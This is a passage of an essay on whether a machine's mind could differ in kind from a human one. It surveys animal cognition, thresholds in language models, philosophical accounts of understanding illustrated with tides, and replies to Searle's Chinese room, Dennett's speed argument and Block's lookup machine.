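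The experiment measured what people can take in without writing anything down. Halford concluded that if the world were five-dimensional, "we would not be able to understand it" (University of Queensland, *How much information is too much information?*, 2005), but that doesn't follow. Anyone with a pencil can do 31 subtractions in a few minutes, and mathematicians work with five dimensions all the time, although they can't picture them.

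Still, the pencil helps only someone who knows which variables to compare. With 20 variables to choose from, there are 15,504 sets of five. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A mind that could see five-way interactions at a glance might notice the one that mattered. This is a difference in degree, but it could determine which discoveries people ever think to look for.

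*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives an example of how much it can help to consider one more variable. A professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market economy by working out how inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange would affect one another. Less expert people named only inflation and unemployment, and relied mostly on their political views. The professor's greater knowledge of economics probably helped him in other ways too.

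### Animals and people

Animals have the only other minds we can compare with ours, so much of the argument about kinds of mind depends on them. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli dispute Darwin's claim that human and animal minds differ only in degree. They argue that many animals can notice how things look alike, but only people reason about relations between relations. In one of Du and Sun's examples, coal is to a furnace as food is to a stomach. A stomach looks nothing like a furnace, so you have to think about the role each thing plays to see the connection.

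Animals have passed some tests that seem to require this. Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell a display of 16 identical pictures from a display of 16 different ones, which looks as if they have the concepts "same" and "different". But their performance gets much worse as the number of pictures falls, even though two different pictures are as good an example of "different" as 16. That is what we would expect if they were responding to the amount of variety in the display. Sixteen different pictures contain 4 bits of variety, two different pictures contain 1, and identical pictures contain none.

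Penn and his colleagues explain many other animal successes in a similar way. The risk is that this sort of explanation could account for almost anything an animal does. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical items, could also match pairs of shapes by whether the shapes in each pair were the same or different. This result is harder to explain by variety, because each pair contained only two shapes. Two birds are not much evidence, but if the result is right, animals have at least the beginnings of the ability.

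In 2024, Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi defended Darwin by arguing that people are special because our ancestors gained a greater general capacity to process information and to share it between memory, attention and learning. On their account, no new mental ability had to evolve separately. A mind with greater capacity can represent more complicated rules, and some of those rules let people do things that no other animal does. In Adler's terms, human thought would be different in kind, but only superficially.

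Child development shows how a difference in degree could produce a difference in kind. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things at once, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cath, then Ann is taller than Cath, but to see this you have to relate three people at once. A mind limited to two could learn each fact separately but never draw the conclusion. Raising the limit from two to three makes a new kind of inference possible.

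Other evidence fits less well with the idea that people simply have more general capacity than other apes. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others and communicating. If people had only gained general capacity, we might have expected the children to be ahead in everything. They seem instead to have a particular disposition to learn from other people, which over a lifetime would give them access to what others have found out.

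An argument from evolution also suggests that greater capacity alone does not explain human intelligence. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection can change brain size fairly quickly. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who infers that human intelligence would have evolved much faster if a bigger brain were enough. The argument is suggestive but far from decisive, because large brains use a lot of energy, and selection may have limited their size for that reason.

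Comparisons with animals don't help much in predicting what a machine could be like. If Penn and his colleagues are right, human and animal minds already differ in kind, so such differences are possible, but it doesn't follow that there is another between our minds and more capable ones. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, more capacity of the same sort was enough to turn something like an ape's mind into ours, and it would be surprising if a further increase changed nothing.

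### Turing's atomic pile

Water turning to steam, the earlier example of a superficial difference in kind, happens at a threshold, and Turing suggested that minds might have one too. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Similarly, an idea given to most minds produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, but a few minds respond with a whole theory.

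The comparison is easy to put into numbers. If each idea leads to $k$ further ideas on average, and $k$ is below 1, then one idea from outside eventually produces a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

ideas, counting itself. With $k = 0.5$ the total is 2, with $k = 0.9$ it is 10, and with $k = 0.99$ it is 100. When $k$ reaches 1, the sum no longer has a limit. At $k = 1.01$, the thousandth round alone would contain about 21,000 ideas. A mind with $k = 1.01$ is only 2 percent more productive at each step than one with $k = 0.99$, but the second always runs dry unless somebody gives it new ideas and the first can go on indefinitely.

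Turing thought animal minds were "very definitely sub-critical" and asked whether a machine could be made super-critical. He did not claim that the comparison proved anything. It also doesn't separate people from animals, since he thought most human minds were sub-critical too. Perhaps a group can be super-critical even if none of its members is, because an idea that prompts no others in one person may prompt two more in someone else.

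The pile analogy also doesn't account for the quality or variety of ideas. The learner with six rules for the lamp could produce predictions forever without ever thinking of the staircase rule, just as an endless list of even numbers contains no odd ones. So crossing Turing's threshold might give a mind an unlimited supply of ideas without letting it grasp any subject it couldn't grasp before.

### Sudden abilities in language models

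In the early 2020s, language models seemed to offer a direct way to look for thresholds, because developers could train similar networks at many sizes. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, including some arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

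Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its expected score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 50 to 90 percent in steps of ten points, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 0.6, 2.8, 11 and 35 percent. On a graph, it looks as if the model could not do the task and then suddenly learned how. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

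This showed that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. The rise may still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit may be useless to the person who asked for it. The finding also did not cover every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text, regardless of size. On some tasks the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, and then improved, even on a measure that gave partial credit.

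Some of the thresholds therefore seem to be real, and others came from how the tests were scored. The models in these studies are long out of date, but whether or not the thresholds were real, the dispute was about superficial differences in kind, because the larger models got their new abilities from more of the same training.

### Talents that no human has

Bostrom bases his idea of quality superintelligence partly on gaps in human ability. Someone with congenital amusia can't recognise a simple tune, though she may be normal in almost every other way, and thinking faster would not help her. Ordinary talents seem to depend on special arrangements in the brain as well as on general processing power. Bostrom therefore suggests that there may be talents no human has, and that a machine could have them without more computing power than a brain. *Superintelligence 5* includes an exercise in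 which readers try to list some.

A mind might differ in kind from ours if it could see how a dozen variables interact as easily as we recognise a friend's face. We recognise faces by combining many features at once, without effort, so a brain with the right machinery can evidently relate a great many things. People who can't recognise faces often use hair, glasses or voice instead, and reach many of the same conclusions more slowly. Lacking a talent like this would make some things harder for a mind to find out, and perhaps change what it was like to know them, but it wouldn't necessarily limit what the mind could find out.

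A recent argument holds that a machine's mind would not differ from ours in kind. On this view, a machine would be faster, have more memory and be able to share knowledge between copies, but it would still perform the same mental operations, just as a crane lifts more than a person can but is still lifting. If the argument is right, the dangers of advanced machines are mostly familiar human faults made worse by speed and scale, and their familiarity would at least make them easier to study.

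The argument is a useful corrective to vague claims about unimaginable minds, but it depends on a complete list of the operations that make up intelligence, and nobody has shown that any list is complete. It also assumes that using the same operations means having the same abilities. AlphaZero and the chip in a washing machine both work by simple steps that any computer can carry out, but only AlphaZero can play chess. Even an increase in equipment can make a difference in kind, which the argument denies, as when a child who could relate two things becomes able to relate three.

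Its supporters add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. Perhaps so, but every such expert and learner so far has been human.

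## What philosophers mean by understanding

Understanding the tides takes more than repeating an expert's explanation of them. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes, and so about what a machine would need. Those who think understanding is an ability will test what the machine can do, while those who think it involves conscious experience may doubt that any test could show whether the machine understands.

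### The tide table and the Moon

Tom keeps his boat in a harbour that it can leave only near high water. He looks up the times in a printed tide table and always reads them correctly. Mona can say what would happen to the tides if there were no Moon. The sea would still rise and fall, because the Sun also raises tides, a little under half the size of the Moon's. These tides would be only about a third as large as today's largest, and high water would come at about the same times every day instead of about 50 minutes later each day.

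Mona can also explain why the Moon matters more, even though the Sun pulls on the Earth nearly 180 times as hard. Tides come from the difference between the pull on the near side of the Earth and the pull on the far side. For a body of mass $M$ at distance $d$, that difference is proportional to $M/d^3$. The Sun has about 27 million times the Moon's mass but is 389 times as far away, so its tides compare with the Moon's as

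$$\frac{27{,}000{,}000}{389^3} \approx 0.46$$

Tom understands the sentence "High water is at 14:10", which only requires knowing the language and a little about the sea. Mona understands why high water comes later each day. Understanding the whole subject of tides would require more, such as knowing why some coasts have only one high water a day. Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that understanding why something is so and understanding a subject do not reduce to each other. Most philosophical accounts start with understanding why.

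### Having a correct explanation

Suppose a reliable friend tells Tom that the Moon's gravity causes the tides. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks this would not be enough for Tom to understand why the tides rise and fall. In Pritchard's version of the case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) discusses, the listener knows the cause but would naturally go on to ask how it produces the effect.

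Kareem Khalifa is more generous. He holds that understanding why something happens just is knowing a correct explanation of it, and that the abilities involved are "especially unspecial". On his account, Tom understands a little and Mona understands more. His scale runs from minimal understanding, through everyday and scientific understanding, to an ideal limit (Wei 2026, *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*). A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit may get credit for understanding in a classroom but not in a university seminar, where the standard is higher.

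Khalifa's lenient standard for understanding has some merit. If understanding required knowing the mechanism, hardly anyone would understand why chopping onions makes their eyes water. But his account also seems to credit people with understanding when they have only memorized an explanation.

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a physics student who gets every exam question about slopes right. She knows the correct explanation of why a block slides along a slope, which is that gravity pulls the block straight down while the slope pushes back on it. But she learned by rote to draw an arrow for that push, and she can't find such forces in other situations. Strevens concludes that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, not just knowing one.

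Strevens identifies grasp with recognition. A person grasps something, such as a force, to the extent that she can pick out instances of it accurately, in varied situations, and without help from other people. After the Second World War, physics teams hired people to search photographs of particle collisions for the tracks of protons and other particles. Someone could become very good at this with little idea what a proton was and no idea how to make the photographs, so he does not count the skill as grasp.

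Tom can recognise the Moon and high water, but not the relation between them. Mona can recognise the same relation on Io, a moon of Jupiter that has no sea, where Jupiter's gravity keeps flexing the rock and this produces many volcanoes. Strevens has worked out his account mainly for simple properties, but expects it to extend to causal relations like this one.

Recognition is in one respect a low standard for grasp. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can recognise primes, so on this account she grasps them firmly, even if she can do nothing else with them. Strevens accepts this because he regards grasp as only a first step towards fuller understanding.

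### What someone who understands can do

Other philosophers think that understanding consists of wider abilities, which Alison Hills calls "cognitive control". Someone who understands why something is so can give the explanation in her own words, follow it when someone else gives it, and extend it to similar cases. If you ask Tom whether a lake has tides, his friend's sentence about the Moon won't help him much. Mona can work out that a lake's tides must be tiny, because the Moon's pull hardly differs from one end of the lake to the other.

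Stephen Grimm, drawing on the philosopher James Woodward, emphasizes what-if questions. He compares understanding to having a map of what depends on what, which a person can adjust in her mind to see what else would change. If the Moon were twice as far away, its tides would be an eighth of their present size, since $2^3 = 8$. Mona's answer about a missing Moon is the sort of answer Grimm has in mind, while Tom's table covers only the actual Moon.

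Hills and Grimm would usually agree about who understands, but not always. Suppose a harbour pilot can say correctly how the currents would change if a sandbank moved, but can't say why. Grimm allows that understanding can be inarticulate, so he could say that the pilot understands the currents. On Hills's account the pilot doesn't understand them, because he can't give an explanation. The same question arises for machines that are very good at something but can't explain it.

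Henk de Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists to the degree that they can use it. Mona uses the theory of gravity to work out what would happen on a lake or without a Moon. Tom benefits from the theory, because other people used it to make his table, but he can't use it himself. Someone who had memorised the formula $M/d^3$ but didn't know when to apply it couldn't use the theory either.

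All of these accounts leave it unclear how much ability is enough for understanding. Mona can't work out from gravity alone when high water will reach Tom's harbour, because the timing depends heavily on the shape of the coast and the sea floor. Tom can look up the time in seconds, so he would do better than her if the only question were when to sail.

### A short rule in place of a long table

Daniel Wilkenfeld's account explains more directly what is wrong with the table. He treats understanding as compression, which means having a compact representation that lets one derive a great deal, instead of a long list of separate facts.

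A year's tide table for one harbour has about 1,400 entries. The people who make such tables don't measure the tides in advance, of course. They calculate the height of the sea at time $t$ by adding up waves:

$$h(t) = h_0 + \sum_i A_i \cos(\omega_i t + \varphi_i)$$

The speeds $\omega_i$ come from the movements of the Earth, Moon and Sun, while the average level $h_0$, the heights $A_i$ and the timings $\varphi_i$ come from measurements in the harbour. American tables typically use 37 waves, so 75 measured numbers are enough to produce next year's table and, with small corrections, tables for many years after that. Mona's formula is even shorter and applies to every planet and moon, but sailors can't use it to work out when to sail.

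Understanding takes more than compression. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had a brass machine built that added up ten such waves with pulleys and a wire, and drew a harbour's future tides on a roll of paper. It derived a year of tides from a compact representation, but few people would say that it understood them. Its operator could even have used it to answer a what-if question, by switching off the pulleys for the Moon's waves so that the pen drew roughly the tides of a world without a Moon. But she would have had to know which pulleys to switch off, so most of the understanding was hers.

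Very general statements can also be too compact. In an example from Wei, someone explains a forest fire by saying that it was caused by lightning, arson, a campfire or a fault in a power line. If the list is complete, it includes the real cause, but the explanation doesn't identify which one it was.

### Wittgenstein and Ryle on understanding as an ability

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that understanding is not a mental event. If he is right, Mona's understanding is not something that happened in her mind when the tides first made sense to her, and her abilities are more than signs of it. He imagines someone who watches another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. Perhaps the formula $n^2 + n - 1$ came to him, or he noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he just felt a sort of relief. None of these events can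 be the understanding, because each could happen to someone who then continued the series wrongly. Understanding also lasts when nothing relevant is happening in the person's mind. Wittgenstein compares it to the ability to play chess, which a player keeps between moves.

Gilbert Ryle had reached a similar conclusion in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, then choosing and applying that rule intelligently would mean consulting another rule, and so on forever. At some point a person must be able to act intelligently without consulting a rule. Ryle regarded understanding as part of this know-how, so a spectator needs much the same skill to follow a game of chess as to play it. He also distinguished skill from habit, which only repeats earlier performances and doesn't adapt to new situations. By that distinction, Tom's use of the table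 is mostly habit.

If they are right, picturing the Moon pulling up the sea is not what makes Mona understand the tides, because Tom could have the same picture in mind and still be unable to answer questions about lakes. But what goes on inside her may still matter. Ryle's argument shows only that understanding can't consist entirely of consulting rules, and Mona's brain may need a working model of the tides to produce her answers.

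### Whether understanding has to be true

Galileo thought the tides came from the sea sloshing as the Earth moved. He could explain his theory, extend it and use it to answer what-if questions, but many of the answers would have been wrong. His theory implied, for example, that the daily tides would continue much as before if the Moon disappeared. Jonathan Kvanvig's view that understanding requires truth fits this case well, since Galileo clearly misunderstood the tides.

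Catherine Elgin disagrees, because scientists often rely on theories they know to be false. In the simplest theory of the tides, deep ocean covers the whole Earth. This is false, but the theory helps people understand why most coasts have two high tides a day. Elgin compares such theories to a paint sample, which can show a customer what a colour is like even if it differs slightly from the shade it stands for.

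Strevens has suggested elsewhere that deliberate falsehoods help by drawing attention to what makes a difference and leaving out what doesn't. This fits the tides well. Leaving out the continents does little harm when explaining why high water usually comes twice a day, but it makes it impossible to predict when high water will reach Tom's harbour. So the two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since both could accept that Mona's theory has to be right about whatever the answer depends on and may be wrong about the rest.

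Machines need this leniency as much as physicists do. A neural network trained on measurements will at best approximate the laws behind them. If every inaccuracy prevented understanding, no network could understand anything in nature, and neither could anyone who learned physics through idealizations such as frictionless slopes.

### Whether it takes consciousness

Many people associate understanding with a feeling that things have fallen into place. De Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter takes off, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm 2006) also argues that understanding is not transparent, meaning that people can't always tell whether they have it.

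For the same reason, asking a machine whether it understands is not much use. Defays (2026) reports in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* that when ChatGPT was asked in February whether it understood the text it produced, it answered that it only predicted patterns. That answer is weak evidence, because developers train such systems in how to talk about themselves.

But experience might matter in some way other than as a feeling of success. *Machine understanding* (2026), a survey by Chen, Grimm and colleagues led from Princeton University, gives an example. Someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and understand this much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. If the improvement lies in consciously imagining the difference, a machine without consciousness would miss it. Or the improvement may be that she can now answer questions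 she would have got wrong before, such as how many Earths would fit side by side across the Sun, and a machine could have that ability too.

The case that consciousness is part of understanding is strongest when the thing understood is itself an experience. A mother might tell her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, even though the girl uses the word correctly. Chen and colleagues point out that experience might be the only way to acquire a good model of love and still not be part of understanding it. Tides are different, because a woman who had never seen the sea could still answer every question about them that Mona can.

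David Chalmers, as Defays explains, avoids part of the dispute by separating three senses of "understanding": being able to explain something, being able to use it, and having the experience of understanding it. A machine might have the first two without the third. Readers of John Searle's Chinese room are often inclined to insist that only the third is real understanding. Anyone who does so has to say why the experience matters when a machine can explain the tides as well as Mona can.

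### Two systems that predict falling objects

Chen and colleagues divide accounts of machine understanding into two families. On ability-based accounts, a system understands something if it performs in the right ways. On model-based accounts, it understands something if it has the right things inside, such as a world model (an internal representation of how some part of the world works).

They illustrate the difference with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a list of measured distances. EQUATION calculates $d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 percent. If understanding were only the score on that test, LOOK-UP would understand falling objects better. Likewise, Tom would understand the tides better than Mona if the only test were the time of high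 water in his harbour.

On a model-based account, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding because it contains the relation between time and distance. Few people who hold an ability-based account would choose LOOK-UP either, since they usually care about new cases. If the list covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no entry for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres.

The two families agree about this case but disagree about how test results relate to understanding. On an ability-based account, doing well over a wide enough range of cases *is* understanding, while on a model-based account it is only indirect evidence of what is inside the system. Each family also has a difficulty that the other avoids. A brain scan might show that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but if he keeps misapplying the law, we would hesitate to say that he understands it. And nobody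 can test an ability completely, so those who rely on performance have to guess how a system would do on untested questions. Examining the system's internals can make that guess much safer, so researchers have good reason to collect both sorts of evidence whichever account they prefer.

Inferring understanding from correct answers is risky with language models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, for example because similar questions were in its training text, and may then fail when someone changes the wording slightly. But they also reject the popular argument that a language model can't understand anything because it only predicts the next word. That argument confuses the task that shaped the system with a full description of what the system does. The same reasoning would imply that human brains can't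 do astronomy, because evolution selected them for survival and reproduction.

### What a machine would need

All the accounts of understanding why allow degrees, though they measure them differently.

| Account | What makes understanding deeper | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing a correct explanation (Khalifa) | A better explanation | Beliefs, or something that does the same job |
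| Grasp as recognition (Strevens) | More accurate recognition of more varied cases | Recognition that doesn't depend on people preparing the cases |
| Control of the explanation (Hills) | Better explanations of more cases | To give, follow and extend explanations |
| What-if questions (Grimm, Woodward) | Right answers about more kinds of change | Right answers about changes it has not met before |
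| Using a theory (de Regt) | More skilful use | To get new results from a theory |
| Compression (Wilkenfeld) | More results from a shorter representation | A compact internal model that it uses for its answers |

*Explicating objectual understanding* proposes measuring someone's understanding of a whole subject by how well she can use a theory of it, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. A machine could do well on the first two whatever we think of the third.

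The table lists no requirement to be human or conscious. Khalifa's requirement may be the hardest to apply, because philosophers disagree about whether current systems have beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest extending belief-based accounts to other internal representations of cause and effect. Strevens's requirement is also awkward for a language model that receives only text. Like the people who searched photographs for protons, the model depends on others to record the world in a form it can read. A system with its own cameras and instruments would depend on others much less.

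What-if questions are easier to test, but if a person has to translate each question into settings, as with Kelvin's brass machine, the machine deserves only some of the credit for the answer. A system that can take a question in ordinary language and work out for itself what would change is much closer to Mona.

### Understanding what the makers do not

None of these accounts depends on what a machine's maker understands. Each concerns the relation between a system and a subject, so a machine could meet the standard for some subject when its makers don't. For example, AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself, can judge positions that nobody has ever reached, and can in effect predict what would change if a knight stood one square to the left. Its millions of weights take up far less space than a table of all possible chess positions would. By the standards of compression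 and what-if questions, it understands chess positions to some degree, and many of them better than the people who built it. On Hills's account it does not understand them because, like the harbour pilot, it can't give or follow an explanation.

If understanding depends on a machine's history, its makers might seem to matter after all. Some philosophers think that a system can understand strawberries, for example, only if real strawberries helped to cause its abilities, perhaps through photographs that people labelled. Kvanvig is less strict than most about how understanding is acquired. He imagines a reader whose dyslexia turns every false statement in a history book into a true one, and thinks that she could still come to understand the history. Pritchard and others think that her success depends far too much on luck to count as understanding.

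Even if they are right, the requirement does not limit a machine to what its makers understand. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its connection with the game was as direct as any human player's. A language model gets its words from people, but it can combine them into explanations that none of those people had thought of. In mathematics, the requirement gives us little reason to distinguish machines from people, since prime numbers don't cause anything and mathematicians have no more contact with them than Claude does.

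For the Riemann proof, it also matters which system we mean. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the same model with access to tools, and both from a group of people and machines. Perhaps neither Alpöge nor Claude understands the whole proof, but together they do, much as a large research team can understand an experiment that no single member could fully explain. To find out what Claude understands by itself, someone could weaken one of the proof's assumptions and ask it which steps would then fail and which could be repaired. Lean could check the repairs. The question would be most informative if nobody, including Alpöge, had worked out the answer beforehand.

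## Thought experiments about correct answers without understanding

If Claude could repair the Riemann proof after someone weakened an assumption, most of the accounts above would count this as evidence of understanding. Searle (1980) argues against that conclusion in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He thinks a person could give perfect answers by following rules without understanding any of the answers. In practice, nobody could follow such rules fast enough to hold a conversation, and much of the later debate is about whether that matters.

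### The man in the room

Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People assume he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could draw conclusions like this because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" concluded that such a program literally understands the story. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of programs only as tools for studying the mind.

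Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well. He understands the English stories but doesn't understand the Chinese ones at all, although he does everything with the Chinese symbols that a computer programmed with the same rules would do.

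He later reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion, which Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes. In slightly plainer words, they are:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their form (syntax), whatever the symbols mean.
2. Syntax is not the same as meaning (semantics), and is not enough to produce it.
3. Minds have contents, so thoughts have meaning.

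Therefore, having a program is never enough by itself for having a mind.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the room is meant to persuade us of. The conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. Searle regards brains as machines, so he thinks machines can think. He allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands French stories less well than English ones, and German stories less well still, but he insists that the computer doesn't understand its stories at all.

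### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle thinks the system can't either.

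That doesn't quite follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. Your immune system can distinguish between two viruses that you have never heard of. Supporters of the reply can likewise say that the memorised rules form a second system in the man's head, which understands Chinese while he does not. Searle objects that this system is nothing like the one that handles the man's English. The English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if taking in information and giving out the right results were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand things too.

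The stomach is a poor comparison, since it can't answer questions about hamburgers. But Searle is right that his opponents can't cite good answers as proof of understanding, because the dispute is over whether good answers are enough. He has a similar problem, since he takes it as obvious that a man and some paper couldn't together understand anything. This may seem obvious partly because we picture a man with a book, when for a modern language model he would need the 200 million sheets of paper in the hand calculation described earlier.

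The robot reply starts from Searle's point about hamburgers. According to the reply, if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle first answers that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but nobody has told him so, and he understands no more than before.

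His ignorance is weaker evidence against understanding here than in the original room. A nerve cell at the back of your brain doesn't know that its signals come from your eyes, yet you can see. The claim was that the *robot* would understand, so this reply depends on the systems reply. The camera and arms supply the connection to hamburgers that Searle said was missing, but they help only if a whole can understand something that the man inside it doesn't.

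In the brain simulator reply, the program imitates every nerve cell firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Searle imagines the man running this program with water pipes, where each connection corresponds to one in the brain. The man looks up which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out at the other end. According to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce mental states.

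Searle assumes that simulating understanding doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a storm doesn't produce rain. His opponents assume that understanding is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. People who think of understanding as an ability, as Hills and Grimm do, have some reason to side with his opponents, while people who think it requires conscious experience may agree with Searle.

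### Whether thinking has to be fast

Dennett thinks Searle overlooks the importance of speed. He begins with *Flatland*, an 1884 novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Someone once objected that such beings were impossible, because on a flat surface you can't connect each of five things to all the others without two wires crossing. But signals could take turns at a crossing, as cars do at traffic lights, so a flat brain is possible, though it would be slow. Dennett argues that a creature isn't intelligent in practice, however complicated its brain, if it can't work out what is changing around it in time to look after itself.

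He then asks us to compare two devices that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. If the fast one needs half a second to notice a car and step back, the slow one needs almost six days. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, so Dennett says we might call it "literally a mind" and refuse to say the same of the slow one. He doesn't think anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. If everything around the slow device slowed down equally, it would cope just as well.

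If he is right, speed alone can produce what Adler would call a superficial difference in kind. But it would be odd if a device gained or lost a mind because its surroundings sped up or slowed down. The argument also works much better for crossing roads than for mathematics. If Mona, who understood the tides, thought a million times more slowly, a question that now takes her a minute would take nearly two years. But her answer would still be right, and she could still explain it. Speed therefore seems to be part of coping with the world but not of understanding a subject.

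Dennett also thought that the brain might be the only thing fast enough to do what it does. He cited Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. Sejnowski doubted that existing electronics could ever match this speed, but a single high-end AI chip now performs about as many simple operations per second, so this reason for doubt no longer holds. Dennett also speculated that molecules inside each nerve cell might do some of the computing, which could make the true figure far higher, though he admitted that this was unlikely.

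Dennett quotes Searle as replying that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", and that a robot that gets around successfully "might be a total zombie", with no mental life. Dennett asks how anyone could then tell. He argues that, for all we know, the brains of left-handed people only imitate the real thing, and asking them wouldn't help. Searle had answered a similar objection in 1980 by saying that the issue is not how he knows that other people have minds but what he is attributing to them. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a silicon brain has a mind, which Searle says is an empirical question.

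Dennett concludes that Searle's real subject is consciousness, although Searle's three premises never mention it. This is plausible, because Searle expects us to imagine being the man in the Chinese room and so see that the man understands nothing.

### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland used speed differently in a 1990 *Scientific American* article. They imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic moves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be enough for light.

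The magnet does make waves, but they oscillate far too slowly and are far too weak for us to see. If the critic moves it back and forth five times a second, each wave is 60,000 kilometres long. Green light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, which is 100 trillion times as often. The Churchlands argued that Searle's room may mislead us in the same way. A man shuffling symbols by hand is so slow, and does so little at once, that we wouldn't notice any understanding in the room even if this kind of process could produce it.

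Searle can answer that the two cases differ, because waving a magnet faster changes the waves it gives off, but a program that runs faster is still the same program. He wrote in 1980 that a program has no causal powers of its own, except to produce the next step when a machine runs it. The machine's other causal properties, including its speed, are irrelevant to the program, because the same program could run on a machine without them. If understanding appeared only above a certain speed, that would confirm his conclusion that the program alone isn't enough. Dennett accepts this much, since he says the right program is no use unless it can run at the right speed.

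That protects Searle's conclusion as he worded it, but not the room as evidence for it. The Churchlands only had to show that looking for understanding in a slow room and finding none is a poor test of whether syntax can produce it, not that speed produces understanding. Without the room, we have to judge the second premise on its own merits, and people who already believed that programs could have minds never found that premise obvious.

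### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent. This contradicts the idea that any machine able to pass Turing's test of conversation must be intelligent.

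An easy objection to the test is that judges are gullible. At a 1991 contest in Boston, five of ten judges mistook a version of ELIZA for a person. ELIZA is a 1960s program that picks out key words and turns the user's remarks into questions. Better judges would have recognized it as a program, so Block needed an example of a machine that no judge could tell from a person.

Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, describes a machine that imitates his Aunt Bubbles for an hour. A keyboard has a limited number of keys and people type at a limited speed, so a judge could type only a finite number of things in an hour. The programmers list them all and write one sensible reply to each. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the machine answers, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." Under each reply, the programmers list everything the judge could type next, write a reply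 to each, and continue until they have covered the whole hour. During the test, the machine only finds its place in the list and prints the reply.

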